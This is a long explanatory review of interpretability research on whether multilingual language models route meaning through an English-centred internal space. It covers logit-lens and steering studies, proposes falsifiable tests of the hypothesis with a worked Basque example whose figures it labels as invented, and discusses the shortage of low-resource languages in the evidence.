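# Testing whether multilingual language models work through an English-centred space in low-resource and typologically distant languages

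## The evidence that models work through English

Developers train most large language models largely on English, yet the same models translate, answer questions and write in dozens of other languages. Studies since 2024 suggest that sentences with the same meaning produce similar internal states about halfway through a model's computation, whatever their language, and that the model turns these states into words of the output language only near the end. The region where these similar states lie is called a shared space. The English-hub hypothesis adds that this space is closer to English than to other languages, and that the model works through it for all languages, including those that have little in common with English.

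Most of the original evidence comes from three papers published in 2024 and 2025, which studied models that newer ones have since replaced. The pattern they report is strong, but it comes from a handful of languages, most of which are related to English and have plenty of written text.

### Hidden states and the logit lens

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the early work examined Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. A stack of layers then revises this vector. Each layer computes a correction from the vectors of the current token and every token before it, and adds the correction to the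 current token's vector. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The middle layers are those between the layers that process the input's words and the layers that prepare the output's words.

To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state *h* of the last token after the final layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *U*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit, which is high when *h* points in much the same direction as that token's row. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

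z = U h,  P(next token = t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A hidden state has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can apply this formula early, for example to the hidden state after layer 20 of 32. This method is called the logit lens. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's GPT-2. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, but by the middle of the network the top candidates were often close to the final ones. Nostalgebraist suggested that the method works because each layer adds a correction to the vector instead of rebuilding it, so hidden states tend to keep the same coordinate system from layer to layer. The word "lens" was a caution, because a hidden state may well hold information that does not look like a guess at the next token, and the method cannot detect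 it.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to a prompt that contained no English. The prompt showed Llama-2 four French words, each with its Chinese translation, then "fleur" with the Chinese left blank. After the final layer, the model correctly ranked "花" first, but in the middle layers the top token was the English word "flower".

### Llama-2's detour through English

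A single prompt is weak evidence, so the group, at the Swiss university EPFL, set out to measure how regular the effect was. Llama-2 suited the purpose because English makes up 89.70% of its two trillion training tokens. German accounts for 0.17% and Chinese for 0.13%, which still comes to 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens. The models come in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively.

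The lens outputs tokens, and it is not always clear which language a token belongs to. For example, "an" is a word in English and a fragment of words in French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore built prompts whose next word was obvious and belonged to only one language. They found 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. They then translated these words into German, French and Russian and removed any that began with the same token as the English version, such as "photographier", which shares its first token with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. For words of several tokens, they added up the probability of every token that could begin the word, so "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower" all count towards "flower".

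Each word appeared in three tasks. In the translation task, the model saw four words with their translations and had to translate a fifth, as in the "fleur" example. In the repetition task, it saw four words, each written twice, and had to repeat a fifth. In the cloze task, it had to supply the word missing from a definition, such as "ball" for the thing people use to play soccer and basketball. GPT-4 wrote the English sentences for the cloze task, and the translation service DeepL translated them into the other languages.

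On translation and cloze prompts with Chinese answers, all three sizes of Llama-2 showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. German, French and Russian showed the same pattern. The only exception was the Chinese repetition task, where the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's or ahead of it. The authors suspected that tokenization was the reason, since every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words.

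Wendler and colleagues used a second measurement, token energy, to argue that the model does something subtler than translate into English, reason there and translate back. The results so far would also fit that simpler account. Token energy measures how much of a hidden state affects the next-token scores. Each row of the unembedding matrix is a token vector, and these vectors are concentrated in some directions of the space. The part of a hidden state orthogonal to all of them has no effect on the scores, though later layers can still use it. The square of the token energy is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and all token vectors, divided by the average squared cosine among the token vectors.

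In the 70-billion-parameter model, translating into Chinese, the measurements fall into three phases:

- **Layers 1–40.** The lens gives an almost even spread over the vocabulary, with an entropy of about 14 bits where a uniform guess would have 15. Token energy is low and no language leads.
- **Layers 41–70.** Entropy drops to one or two bits and the English word dominates, but token energy stays at about 20%.
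- **Layers 71–80.** Entropy remains low, token energy climbs from 20% to 30%, and the Chinese word takes over.

The argument rests on the combination of results in layers 41 to 70. If the hidden state simply encoded the English word "flower", it should lie close to the token vectors, as it does at the end for "花", but it does not. The paper interprets the hidden state at this depth as representing the concept of a flower, together with context and the language the answer must be in. On this interpretation, the English token lies nearest to that concept because the model saw so much English in training. The paper concludes that "the model's internal lingua franca is not English but concepts", and that those concepts lean towards English, which would make English a pivot in meaning rather than vocabulary.

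This last step is less well supported than the measurements it rests on. Low token energy means that much of a middle-layer hidden state has no bearing on the next token, but it doesn't show what that part encodes, or whether it encodes the same thing for French and Chinese prompts. The paper acknowledges a limited understanding of how this concept space is organised, and notes that anything in a hidden state besides a guess at the next token appears as noise in its lens results.

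In an appendix, the group tried the method on Estonian, a language with far less data. They gave Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, 99 Estonian words, only one of which was a single token. On the translation task, the English word was again more probable than the Estonian one in the middle layers, and the Estonian word led only at the end, although the model answered correctly much less often than in the main languages. On the repetition task, Estonian resembled Chinese, overtaking English as early as the intermediate layers. On the cloze task, the model never produced the right word after its last layer, and the Estonian probability was slightly higher in the middle layers, where English dominated, than at the end. A success rate of zero leaves little to interpret, and any test on a poorly supported language will face this difficulty.

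### English in open-ended text

Prompting for single words in rigid templates tests only a narrow part of what models do. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the logit lens to every word that four models produced when writing freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin Chinese. The models were Google's Gemma-2-27b, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, which Cohere built for multilingual use.

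Each model generated 720 sentences. For every word, the researchers gathered the English words and fragments that the lens found in the hidden states and asked another model, GPT-4o, to pick the closest match and grade it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). A grade of 4 or 5 meant that the word had gone through English. They checked 100 of these judgements by hand. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* gives the following shares of words that passed through English, with error margins of about 0.01:

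| Model | Official training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The averages fall as the number of training languages rises, as would be expected if training on more languages made models rely less on English. Schut and colleagues noted that this cannot fully explain the averages, since French and German are well represented in both Mixtral and Llama-3.1, and they proposed model size as a further cause. Size also fits the results poorly. Aya has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 but sends fewer words through English, and Mixtral is smaller than Llama-3.1 only in the number of parameters active on any one token, not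 in total.

Within a single model, the connection with training data is weaker still. Dutch and Mandarin, which are not among Llama-3.1's eight official languages, show slightly lower shares than French and German, which are. The official list is only a rough guide to the training corpus, so the comparison is not decisive, but these figures give no evidence that the model relies more on English for less-supported languages.

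The kind of word made more difference. As Llama-3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed English versions of "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) before the French ones, but no English versions of "du" or "le". Across the generated text, nouns and verbs often appeared first in English, but in Aya and Llama-3.1 prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did. Some of the apparent English is ambiguous, because "water" is the same word in Dutch and English, and such cases were marked separately. The scoring looked only for English equivalents, so although a share of 0.55 shows that English words can often be found, it does not measure how often a search for French equivalents of Dutch words would have succeeded.

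To find out whether the English-leaning states have any influence on what a model writes, Schut and colleagues intervened in them. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to hidden states during generation in order to push the output towards a topic, language or behaviour:

h ← h + γv,  for example with v = h(love) − h(hate)

Here γ sets the strength of the push. Subtracting one hidden state from the other should remove what love and hate have in common and leave only what distinguishes them.

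The test used 72 target words, with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each word in every language. The prompt "She took a", for example, could continue with "bus" or "walk". The researchers derived a topic vector for each target word from the example sentences in one language and added a second vector to keep the output in the desired language. They counted a success when the generated sentence contained the target word and did not degenerate into repetition. Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Vectors for the same topic from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they were similar but not interchangeable.

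A smaller experiment on capital cities gave similar evidence. The group blended the hidden state for "The capital of Canada is" with that of its translation and let the model continue from the mixture. Accuracy stayed roughly between the levels for the two languages, which suggests that they share a representation of the fact. However, all four models were most likely to answer in English.

### Whether the shared space is English

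Both groups found English in the middle layers but drew different conclusions. Wendler and colleagues described a concept space that all languages share and that happens to be closer to English. Schut and colleagues objected that in a truly universal space, English "cat" and Dutch "kat" would have the same representation, and steering vectors from any language should work equally well. They found that English vectors worked better, and concluded that the models make choices about meaning in an English-centred space but handle grammatical words in the language of the text.

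The steering result rules out a strictly neutral space, but Wendler and colleagues had not claimed one. English steering should work better on their account too, because if concepts lie closer to their English expressions, an English sentence should yield a cleaner vector for a concept than a Dutch sentence does. Vectors from English text may also contain less noise simply because these models perform best in English, whatever space they use internally. Better steering from English therefore does not settle how far the content of the middle layers is the same across languages, which remains in dispute.

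Schut and colleagues suggested ways to reconcile the findings. A model may encode a concept in several forms and use only some of them when it writes, and the Llama-2 study dealt mainly with encoding. The tasks also differed. A prompt with a single correct next token concentrates probability on one word, whereas free text allows many continuations and includes the articles and prepositions that the Llama-2 word lists left out.

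### The semantic hub hypothesis

The case for a shared space also rests on evidence other than the logit lens. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) borrows an idea from neuroscience, that a central "hub" in the brain integrates meaning from "spokes" such as vision and hearing. It proposes that language models do something similar with every kind of input. Its first claim is that inputs with the same meaning have more similar hidden states than inputs with unrelated meanings. Its second is that a middle-layer hidden state should be closer to the next word in the training data's dominant language than to the next word in the input language.

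The similarity claim was tested by comparing hidden states, layer by layer, for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. A sentence and its translation had more similar hidden states than mismatched pairs did, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama-2, Llama-3, the Chinese-dominated Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, a multilingual model with a fairly balanced training mixture.

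To test the claim about the dominant language, they gave Llama-3 the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. From layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the network, the lens favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word. The detour through English therefore appears in ordinary prose as well as in word lists.

The most informative comparison came from Baichuan-2. When it processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese and only its last layers were closer to English. This is the reverse of the pattern in Llama-2, and it makes the training mixture a much likelier cause than any special property of English. The hub would then be whichever language was most common in the training data. BLOOM showed no dominant language in its middle layers, as one would predict for a model trained on a balanced mix of languages, but this may only reflect the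 logit lens's failure to produce readable output for that model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on BLOOM, and Wu and colleagues mostly saw meaningless symbols when they applied it there.

The hypothesis also extends beyond human languages. When Llama-2 reached a comma in a list in Python code, the lens favoured the English word "and" in the middle layers and the correct piece of code only at the end. In LLaVA, which takes images as well as text, patches of plain colour sometimes decoded to the colour's English name. Interventions based on English words also affected how models processed other kinds of input. By adding the difference between two English number words to the hidden states, the researchers made the Llama models change a term in a sum and then repair the equation.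 The highest success rate was above 90%.

Wu and colleagues also steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text, using the difference between "Good" and "Bad" or between their Spanish and Chinese equivalents. They found the English pair about as effective as the pair in the language of the text, and took this as support for a hub shared by all languages. In Llama-2, however, the English pair sometimes worked better. When they tried to make Spanish text more negative, the English pair lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 without steering to 0.097, while the Spanish pair lowered it only to 0.143. The data therefore give some support to shared concepts, where the pairs were equally effective, and some to an English-centred space, where the English pair had an advantage.

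### Later models

These results come from models released between 2022 and 2024, all with public parameters because the logit lens needs access to the hidden states and the unembedding matrix. Later work has confirmed the general layout but suggests that the role of English varies more than it first appeared.

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found that the smaller Aya-23 model, which has balanced training data, draws on related languages during translation rather than on a single English pivot. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, ran translation, copying and cloze tasks on Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Llama-2 kept a high probability on English words even in translations that involved no English. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker again in Apertus, where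 the probability of the target language also rose earlier. They also found that the logit lens shows a stronger English signal than methods that measure the position of hidden states directly.

English still appears in the newer measurements. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracks the probability that the lens assigns to English function words when the language pair is English and Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. This probability rises from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then falls to 0.03 by layer 33. The result seems to conflict with Schut and colleagues' finding that grammatical words mostly bypass English, but the measures differ. A general rise in English function words need not include the equivalent of the word the model goes on to write. English is also one of the two languages in this pair, unlike in the "fleur" prompt.

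*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks depends on the language in the early and late layers but is similar across languages in the middle layers. Models perform better in languages whose tokens are routed more like English tokens in those middle layers. The languages a model handles worst may therefore also be the ones that make least use of the shared subnetworks, in which case evidence from well-supported languages would overstate how general the hub is.

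### The languages behind the evidence

The three founding papers tested few languages. Wendler and colleagues used French, German, Russian and Chinese, with Estonian in an appendix. Schut and colleagues used Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Wu and colleagues relied on Chinese and added Spanish for steering. Five of these seven languages are Indo-European, like English, and Dutch and German are among English's closest relatives. Chinese is the main exception, so the evidence from these papers on languages unlike English comes mostly from Chinese.

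A language can differ from English in three ways that don't always occur together. It may be low-resource, meaning that the model saw little text in it. It may have a different ancestry, as all languages outside the Indo-European family do. Or it may be typologically distant, meaning that it differs in structure, for example in word order, word formation or sounds. Hindi is Indo-European, like English, but puts the verb at the end of the sentence. Indonesian is unrelated to English but shares its basic word order and inflects its words very little. Faroese is closely related to English but has few speakers and little text.

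Chinese is not Indo-European and is typologically distant from English: it uses tone to distinguish words, does not inflect verbs for tense and places relative clauses before the noun. But it is one of the best-documented languages in the world. It makes up only 0.13% of Llama-2's training data, but that is 2.6 billion tokens, not far short of German. Schut and colleagues nonetheless class Chinese and Dutch as "lower-resource" because most of their models do not officially cover them, so the label is uninformative unless it is defined. Finding that a model works through English when it processes Chinese is evidence that the pattern can hold in a different language family and structure, but not that it holds when data are scarce. The founding papers' only evidence on scarce data comes from the 99 Estonian words, tested in one small model that failed one of the three tasks.

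## Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail in a given language

The claim that models work through English is hard to test in a given language unless it is clear what would count as evidence against it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) showed how to strengthen this kind of claim, using the example of neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves in an image. No observation could contradict the statement that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network. The prediction that such neurons exist could be false, but confirming it would not show that the network needs them. A better hypothesis predicts that accuracy will fall when a researcher disables the neurons. A strong one predicts by how much, and is compared with a rival explanation that makes its own prediction.

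Most of the evidence for an English hub shows only that English words appear in the middle layers. Going further requires splitting the hypothesis into claims that can be true or false separately.

### Four claims

For a given model and language, the English-hub hypothesis makes four claims:

1. Entry: sentences in the language enter the shared space.
2. Centre: that space lies nearer to English than to any other candidate language.
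3. Use: the model uses the space to produce its answer.
4. Both directions: the other claims hold when the model reads the language and when it writes it.

Wu and colleagues put the entry claim in a form that can be checked. Let h(x) be the middle-layer hidden state for a sentence x, let x′ be its translation, and let u be an unrelated sentence in the same language as x′. Then the claim is that

sim(h(x), h(x′)) > sim(h(x), h(u))

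where sim is usually the cosine similarity. The comparison with u is needed because a raw similarity of, say, 0.8 is hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions. The claim fails if, over many sentences, translations are no closer than unrelated sentences. Entry can also be partial. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that Japanese and Korean do not fully converge with the shared space even in the middle layers, while Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout. A test should therefore report the size of the gap as well as its sign.

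For the centre claim, Wu and colleagues compared the dominant training language with the input language. That is too few candidates for a verdict on English, which must beat every plausible rival c:

sim(h(x), English) > sim(h(x), c) for every other candidate c

The claim that the space is centred on English fails if another language is consistently nearer than English, or if no language leads. The candidate languages should include the tested language, its relatives and the major languages of its region, and researchers have to fix the list beforehand because it affects the result. When Bayazit and colleagues went from nine candidate languages to 21, the leading language generally scored lower, and the leader was more often a language other than that of the prompt. To avoid counting near-ties, they also defined a "confident pivot", in which a language outside the task leads with a probability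 of at least 0.6. The logit lens gives a stronger English signal than measures of position do, so researchers must also report their method with any verdict on the claim.

Testing the use claim requires an intervention. The claim fails if changing the hidden state within the shared space alters the answer no more than a random change of the same size does. Good performance cannot replace this test. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) found that models did not always need a consistent internal language to perform well on translation and on questions about geography and culture, because they adapted to the target language near the final layers.

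Reading and writing need separate tests, with English as neither the input nor the output. In translation tasks covering 13 languages, Trinley and colleagues found that the choice of output language significantly affected the internal probabilities of 12 languages, while the choice of input language affected only seven. English may also appear in the middle layers during writing for reasons unrelated to meaning, since *Language Defaults Before Content* found that these layers default to English and Latin script before they settle on the target language.

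### Five possible outcomes

These claims separate five outcomes, of which only one is an English hub.

| Outcome | Translations closer than unrelated sentences? | Nearest language in the middle layers | Verdict on the English-hub hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hub | Yes | English | Supported, if the use claim holds in both directions |
| Hub in another language | Yes | One other language | Refuted for this language |
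| Neutral space | Yes | No consistent leader | Refuted for this language |
| Separate region | No, or only weakly | The language itself or its relatives | Refuted for this language |
| No usable processing | Not informative | Not informative | Undecided |

There is some evidence for a neutral space. BLOOM may have one, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, argue that models develop a core of parameters tied to no particular language. There are also hints of separate regions. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, found that the structure of models' representations differed more from English for low-resource languages than for high- and mid-resource ones. This does not necessarily mean that low-resource languages have separate regions,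 because a language can enter the shared space and still occupy an unusual part of it.

### Models with a different centre

If the claim of an English centre can fail, some models should have a different centre. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for one in three 13-billion-parameter models trained on different amounts of Japanese. Llama-2's training data is 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese and the rest English. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half Japanese and half English.

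The test used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, with the same kinds of translation, repetition and cloze tasks as the original Llama-2 study. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the researchers chose words that the two languages write differently. Many of these words take several tokens. To score them, they applied the logit lens at a given layer to get the probability of the first token, fed that token to the model, got the probability of the next token at the same layer, and so on. The word's score is the product of these probabilities.

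When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2 went through English, Swallow showed a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp showed mostly Japanese, with almost no English in the repetition and cloze tasks. LLM-jp's result fits a Japanese hub, but it also fits a separate region for Japanese, because Japanese was the language of the answer. The French and Chinese tasks are more informative because Japanese is neither the input nor the output. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese was considerably more probable than English when the answer was in Chinese, and English was more probable than Japanese when it was in French. Swallow used both, with English ahead. Its translations between French and Chinese did not fit the pattern, as they showed more Japanese when the target was French, and Zhong and colleagues could only guess at the cause.

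One model can therefore have two centres and rely more on the one closer to the language it is generating. A result from one language may not hold in another, even in the same model. A researcher who tested LLM-jp only in French would conclude that it relies on English.

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to eight models, two each for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. In each pair, one was an English-centred model trained further in the pair's language, and the other was trained from scratch on a bilingual or multilingual mixture. On cloze tasks in that language, most of the adapted models still relied mainly on English in the middle layers, although the new language also appeared. The models trained from scratch relied mainly on their own language. The exception was Lucie, whose training data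 was 33.3% English and 32.1% French. It sometimes favoured English words, perhaps because some of them also exist in French. In translation, the models trained from scratch tended to move from a language similar to the source to one similar to the target, so the nearest language can also depend on the layer.

More recent models show a similar contrast. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifts towards English at an earlier layer than a Swallow model does. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training mixture, because the models also differ in other ways. LLM-jp, for example, has a vocabulary three times as large as Llama-2's and was trained on less than a sixth as much text. Models trained from scratch on chosen mixtures, such as those in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), come closer to doing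 so.

Trinley and colleagues tested Aya-23, which was trained on a broader mixture of languages. They compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama-3.1-8B, which is trained mainly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese. Each model completed 54 word-translation tasks drawn from 13 languages, with five worked examples in every prompt. At each layer, they added up the lens probabilities of all synonyms of the answer in each language, then compared the areas under the resulting curves.

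The paper reports that Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 differed significantly in eight of the 13 languages after correction for multiple comparisons, but it lists only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. In translation from English to Chinese, Aya-23 also gave noticeable probability to Japanese between layers 20 and 27. Some of this may come from characters that Japanese and Chinese share. The word list reduced this overlap but probably did not remove it. English still had significantly higher probabilities than the other languages. Aya-23 therefore shows a weaker English centre with more languages active around it. Whether the centre claim holds depends on how large a lead English must have, so that margin should also be set before the test.

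### The competence threshold

A missing hub is weak evidence against the hypothesis if the model has little ability in the language. If a model cannot extract the meaning of a Swahili sentence, its hidden states will not resemble those for the English translation, however it processes the languages it handles well. This is a floor problem, because below some level of ability every hypothesis about how a model processes a language predicts that no hub will appear. The Estonian cloze task described earlier, in which Llama-2-7B never produced the right word, is an example.

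A low score can also come from the test itself. Unless a speaker of the language checks the test words, researchers can't tell whether the words are poor or the model's knowledge is. Zhong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to translate words into Arabic and could not check the translations by hand. They suspect that this is why Arabic answers had low probabilities even in models built for Arabic.

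A test should therefore begin with a competence threshold, a minimum score that the model must reach in the language before anyone interprets its hidden states. The amount of training data is not a substitute for this score. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three models on comprehension in 12 languages and found that they scored systematically higher in several Romance languages, including some with fewer resources, than in English. Reading and writing should be scored separately, using the same kind of task as the main experiment. In the Estonian cloze task, the English words in the middle layers are consistent with a model that understood the definition but could not write the Estonian word. If so, a single score would have hidden the model's ability to read Estonian.

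Even above the threshold, correct and incorrect answers should be analysed separately. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, using 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They took models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, made them reason in the language of the question, and compared their hidden states with those for the same problem in English. A problem counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts was right. The hidden states for German were strongly aligned with those for English whether or not the model solved the problem, while those for Thai were aligned mainly when it did. Those for Swahili were only weakly aligned with English in either case and were relatively closer to those for the other languages.

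The Thai result shows why the threshold is needed, because an average over all answers would have understated the alignment on problems the model could solve. The Swahili result is harder to attribute to poor performance, since alignment remained weak even on solved problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that Swahili occupies a more autonomous region, though they note that relatedness between languages may also affect the similarities.

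### Whether the threshold protects the hypothesis from refutation

Every test relies on background assumptions, so a defender of the English hub could misuse the threshold by blaming each failure on the model's poor knowledge of the language. The philosopher Karl Popper accepted that scientists may change an assumption to save a theory, but only if the change leads to new predictions that could turn out false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a theory protected by untestable excuses is no longer scientific.

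The competence threshold meets this standard only if the researcher scores competence from the model's answers alone and sets the pass mark before examining the model's internals. Languages below the pass mark must count as undecided, not as support for the hypothesis. If a language passes and the model shows no English-centred hub for it, the hypothesis is refuted for that language, and the researcher may not raise the pass mark afterwards.

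The threshold also leads to a new prediction. If a model lacks the hub in a language because it knows that language poorly, the hub should appear in a comparable model that knows it better. Liu and colleagues' models could be used to test this. When the models had to answer from partial reasoning, average accuracy in Swahili rose from 0.10 in the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.38 in the 32-billion-parameter version, while English rose from 0.52 to 0.75. If the larger model's internal representations of Swahili were no closer to those of English, poor knowledge of the language would not explain the missing hub well.

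It also matters whether the method can return a negative result. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends trying methods on systems whose design is known, and deriving predictions that differ from those for untrained models. Baichuan-2 and LLM-jp come close to being systems of known design, since their developers trained them on large amounts of Chinese and Japanese. The logit lens returned those languages from their middle layers, so it does not return English for every model.

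Excluding languages that fall below a pass mark can bias the test towards the hypothesis, wherever the mark is set. Models may become competent in a language partly because they process it through the English hub, as the mixture-of-experts results described earlier would allow. The languages that pass would then be the ones most likely to fit the hypothesis. The hypothesis could still fail, because a model might handle a language well in a separate region, but it would cover only languages that the model knows. A study should therefore report how many languages it excluded, and should not claim from those that passed that models work through English "for all languages".

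### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests one model on Basque, which is unrelated to English and surrounded by Spanish and French. **All numbers in this example are invented.** The model translates 200 words from Basque into Chinese to test reading and 200 from Chinese into Basque to test writing. The candidate centres are English, Spanish, French and Basque. After the competence check, only correctly translated words count.

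To test the entry claim, the researcher compares the middle-layer states with those from Turkish-to-Finnish prompts, which share neither input nor output language with the Basque tasks. The states should be more similar when the correct answers to both prompts have the same meaning. To test the use claim, the researcher copies the state for a different word from a Turkish-to-Finnish prompt into the Basque task, a method called activation patching, then counts how often the answer changes to that word in the correct output language. As a control, the researcher makes a random change of the same size to the state instead.

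| Check | Rule set in advance | Reading Basque (invented) | Writing Basque (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Lower end of the 95% interval above 50% | 148 of 200 correct: 74% (68–80%) | 122 of 200 correct: 61% (54–68%) |
| Entry | Same-word similarity higher by at least 0.05 | 0.71 against 0.55 | 0.66 against 0.54 |
| Centre | English nearest most often, by at least 20 points | English 57%, Spanish 21%, French 12%, Basque 10% | Spanish 52%, English 27%, Basque 12%, French 9% |
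| Use | Answer changes at least 30 points more often than in the control | 64% against 1% | 49% against 1% |

The model passes the competence check for both reading and writing Basque, so both sets of results count. In reading, the entry, centre and use claims all hold, which supports an English hub. In writing, Basque still enters a shared space and the model still uses it, but the space is closer to Spanish than to English. The claim about both directions therefore fails, so the English-hub hypothesis is false for Basque in this model.

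If the model had translated only 62 of the 200 words into Basque correctly (31%, interval 25–37%), the writing results would not have counted, however strongly they pointed to Spanish. The conclusion would then have been that the model uses an English hub for reading, with writing left undecided.

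## Why the evidence comes from a few well-resourced languages

Researchers have seldom run a test like the Basque one on a real low-resource language. Most study languages that are easier to test because they have plenty of text, translations and speakers the researchers can reach. Some obstacles to testing low-resource languages are practical, and money or a better method would remove them. Others arise because models perform poorly in these languages, which limits what any test can show.

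### The languages studied so far

Eight of the main studies from 2024 to 2026 covered between three and 27 languages each, including English.

| Study | Languages | Outside the Indo-European family |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | 3 | Chinese |
| Zhong and colleagues (2024) | 4 | Chinese, Japanese |
| Wendler and colleagues (2024) | 6 | Chinese, and Estonian in an appendix |
| *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) | 5 | Chinese |
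| Zhong and colleagues (2025) | 5 | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese |
| Trinley and colleagues (2025) | 13 | Chinese, Japanese and Korean, among the 13 |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 11 | Thai and Swahili, among the 11 |
| Bayazit and colleagues (2026) | 27 | Arabic, Chinese, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Turkish |

Chinese appears in at least seven of the eight sets. Even the largest set, from Bayazit and colleagues, has 19 Indo-European languages among its 27 and includes no languages from sub-Saharan Africa or Indigenous languages of the Americas. The researchers say they exclude very low-resource languages. The two languages in their set with the fewest speakers are Icelandic, a Germanic language like English, and Galician, which is very close to Portuguese. The tests with a known answer, which are most comparable to the original Llama-2 study, covered fewer languages still,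 with six in the main results for copying and cloze tasks and nine for translation.

*Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025), a wider survey of 226 papers published up to February 2025, found the same imbalance. It counted a language as low-resource if it made up no more than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Such languages accounted for only 8% of the papers. Among studies of better-resourced languages, 30% involved Chinese, 16% German and 10% French. The search terms included every language with more than a million speakers, so a narrow search is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

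The low-resource studies also tend to use ready-made tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input word contributed to a prediction. They do not show where hidden states lie relative to English, so even this 8% contains little evidence about a hub. Safety research has a similar gap. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that even well-resourced languages other than English received minimal attention.

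*ABAQUS* (2026), an index of language resources, finds 4,559 languages with some presence in public corpora, models or benchmarks and 3,609 with none. The 27 languages in the largest comparison are about 0.3% of the total. Presence can also mean very little, because the index includes machine-translated text.

### Words that take many tokens

The original test measures the probability of a single next token, so it works best when the answer is one token long. Whether a word is a single token depends on how the tokenizer was built. Llama-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text. Words that are frequent in the sample therefore end up as single tokens. If the sample is mostly English, words that are common only in Estonian stay split into several tokens.

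In the word lists of Wendler and colleagues, just over half of the French words are single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian words and only one of the 99 Estonian words. Every Chinese word is a single token, but only because the researchers chose the list that way. Choosing words by the same rule in Estonian would have left almost nothing to test.

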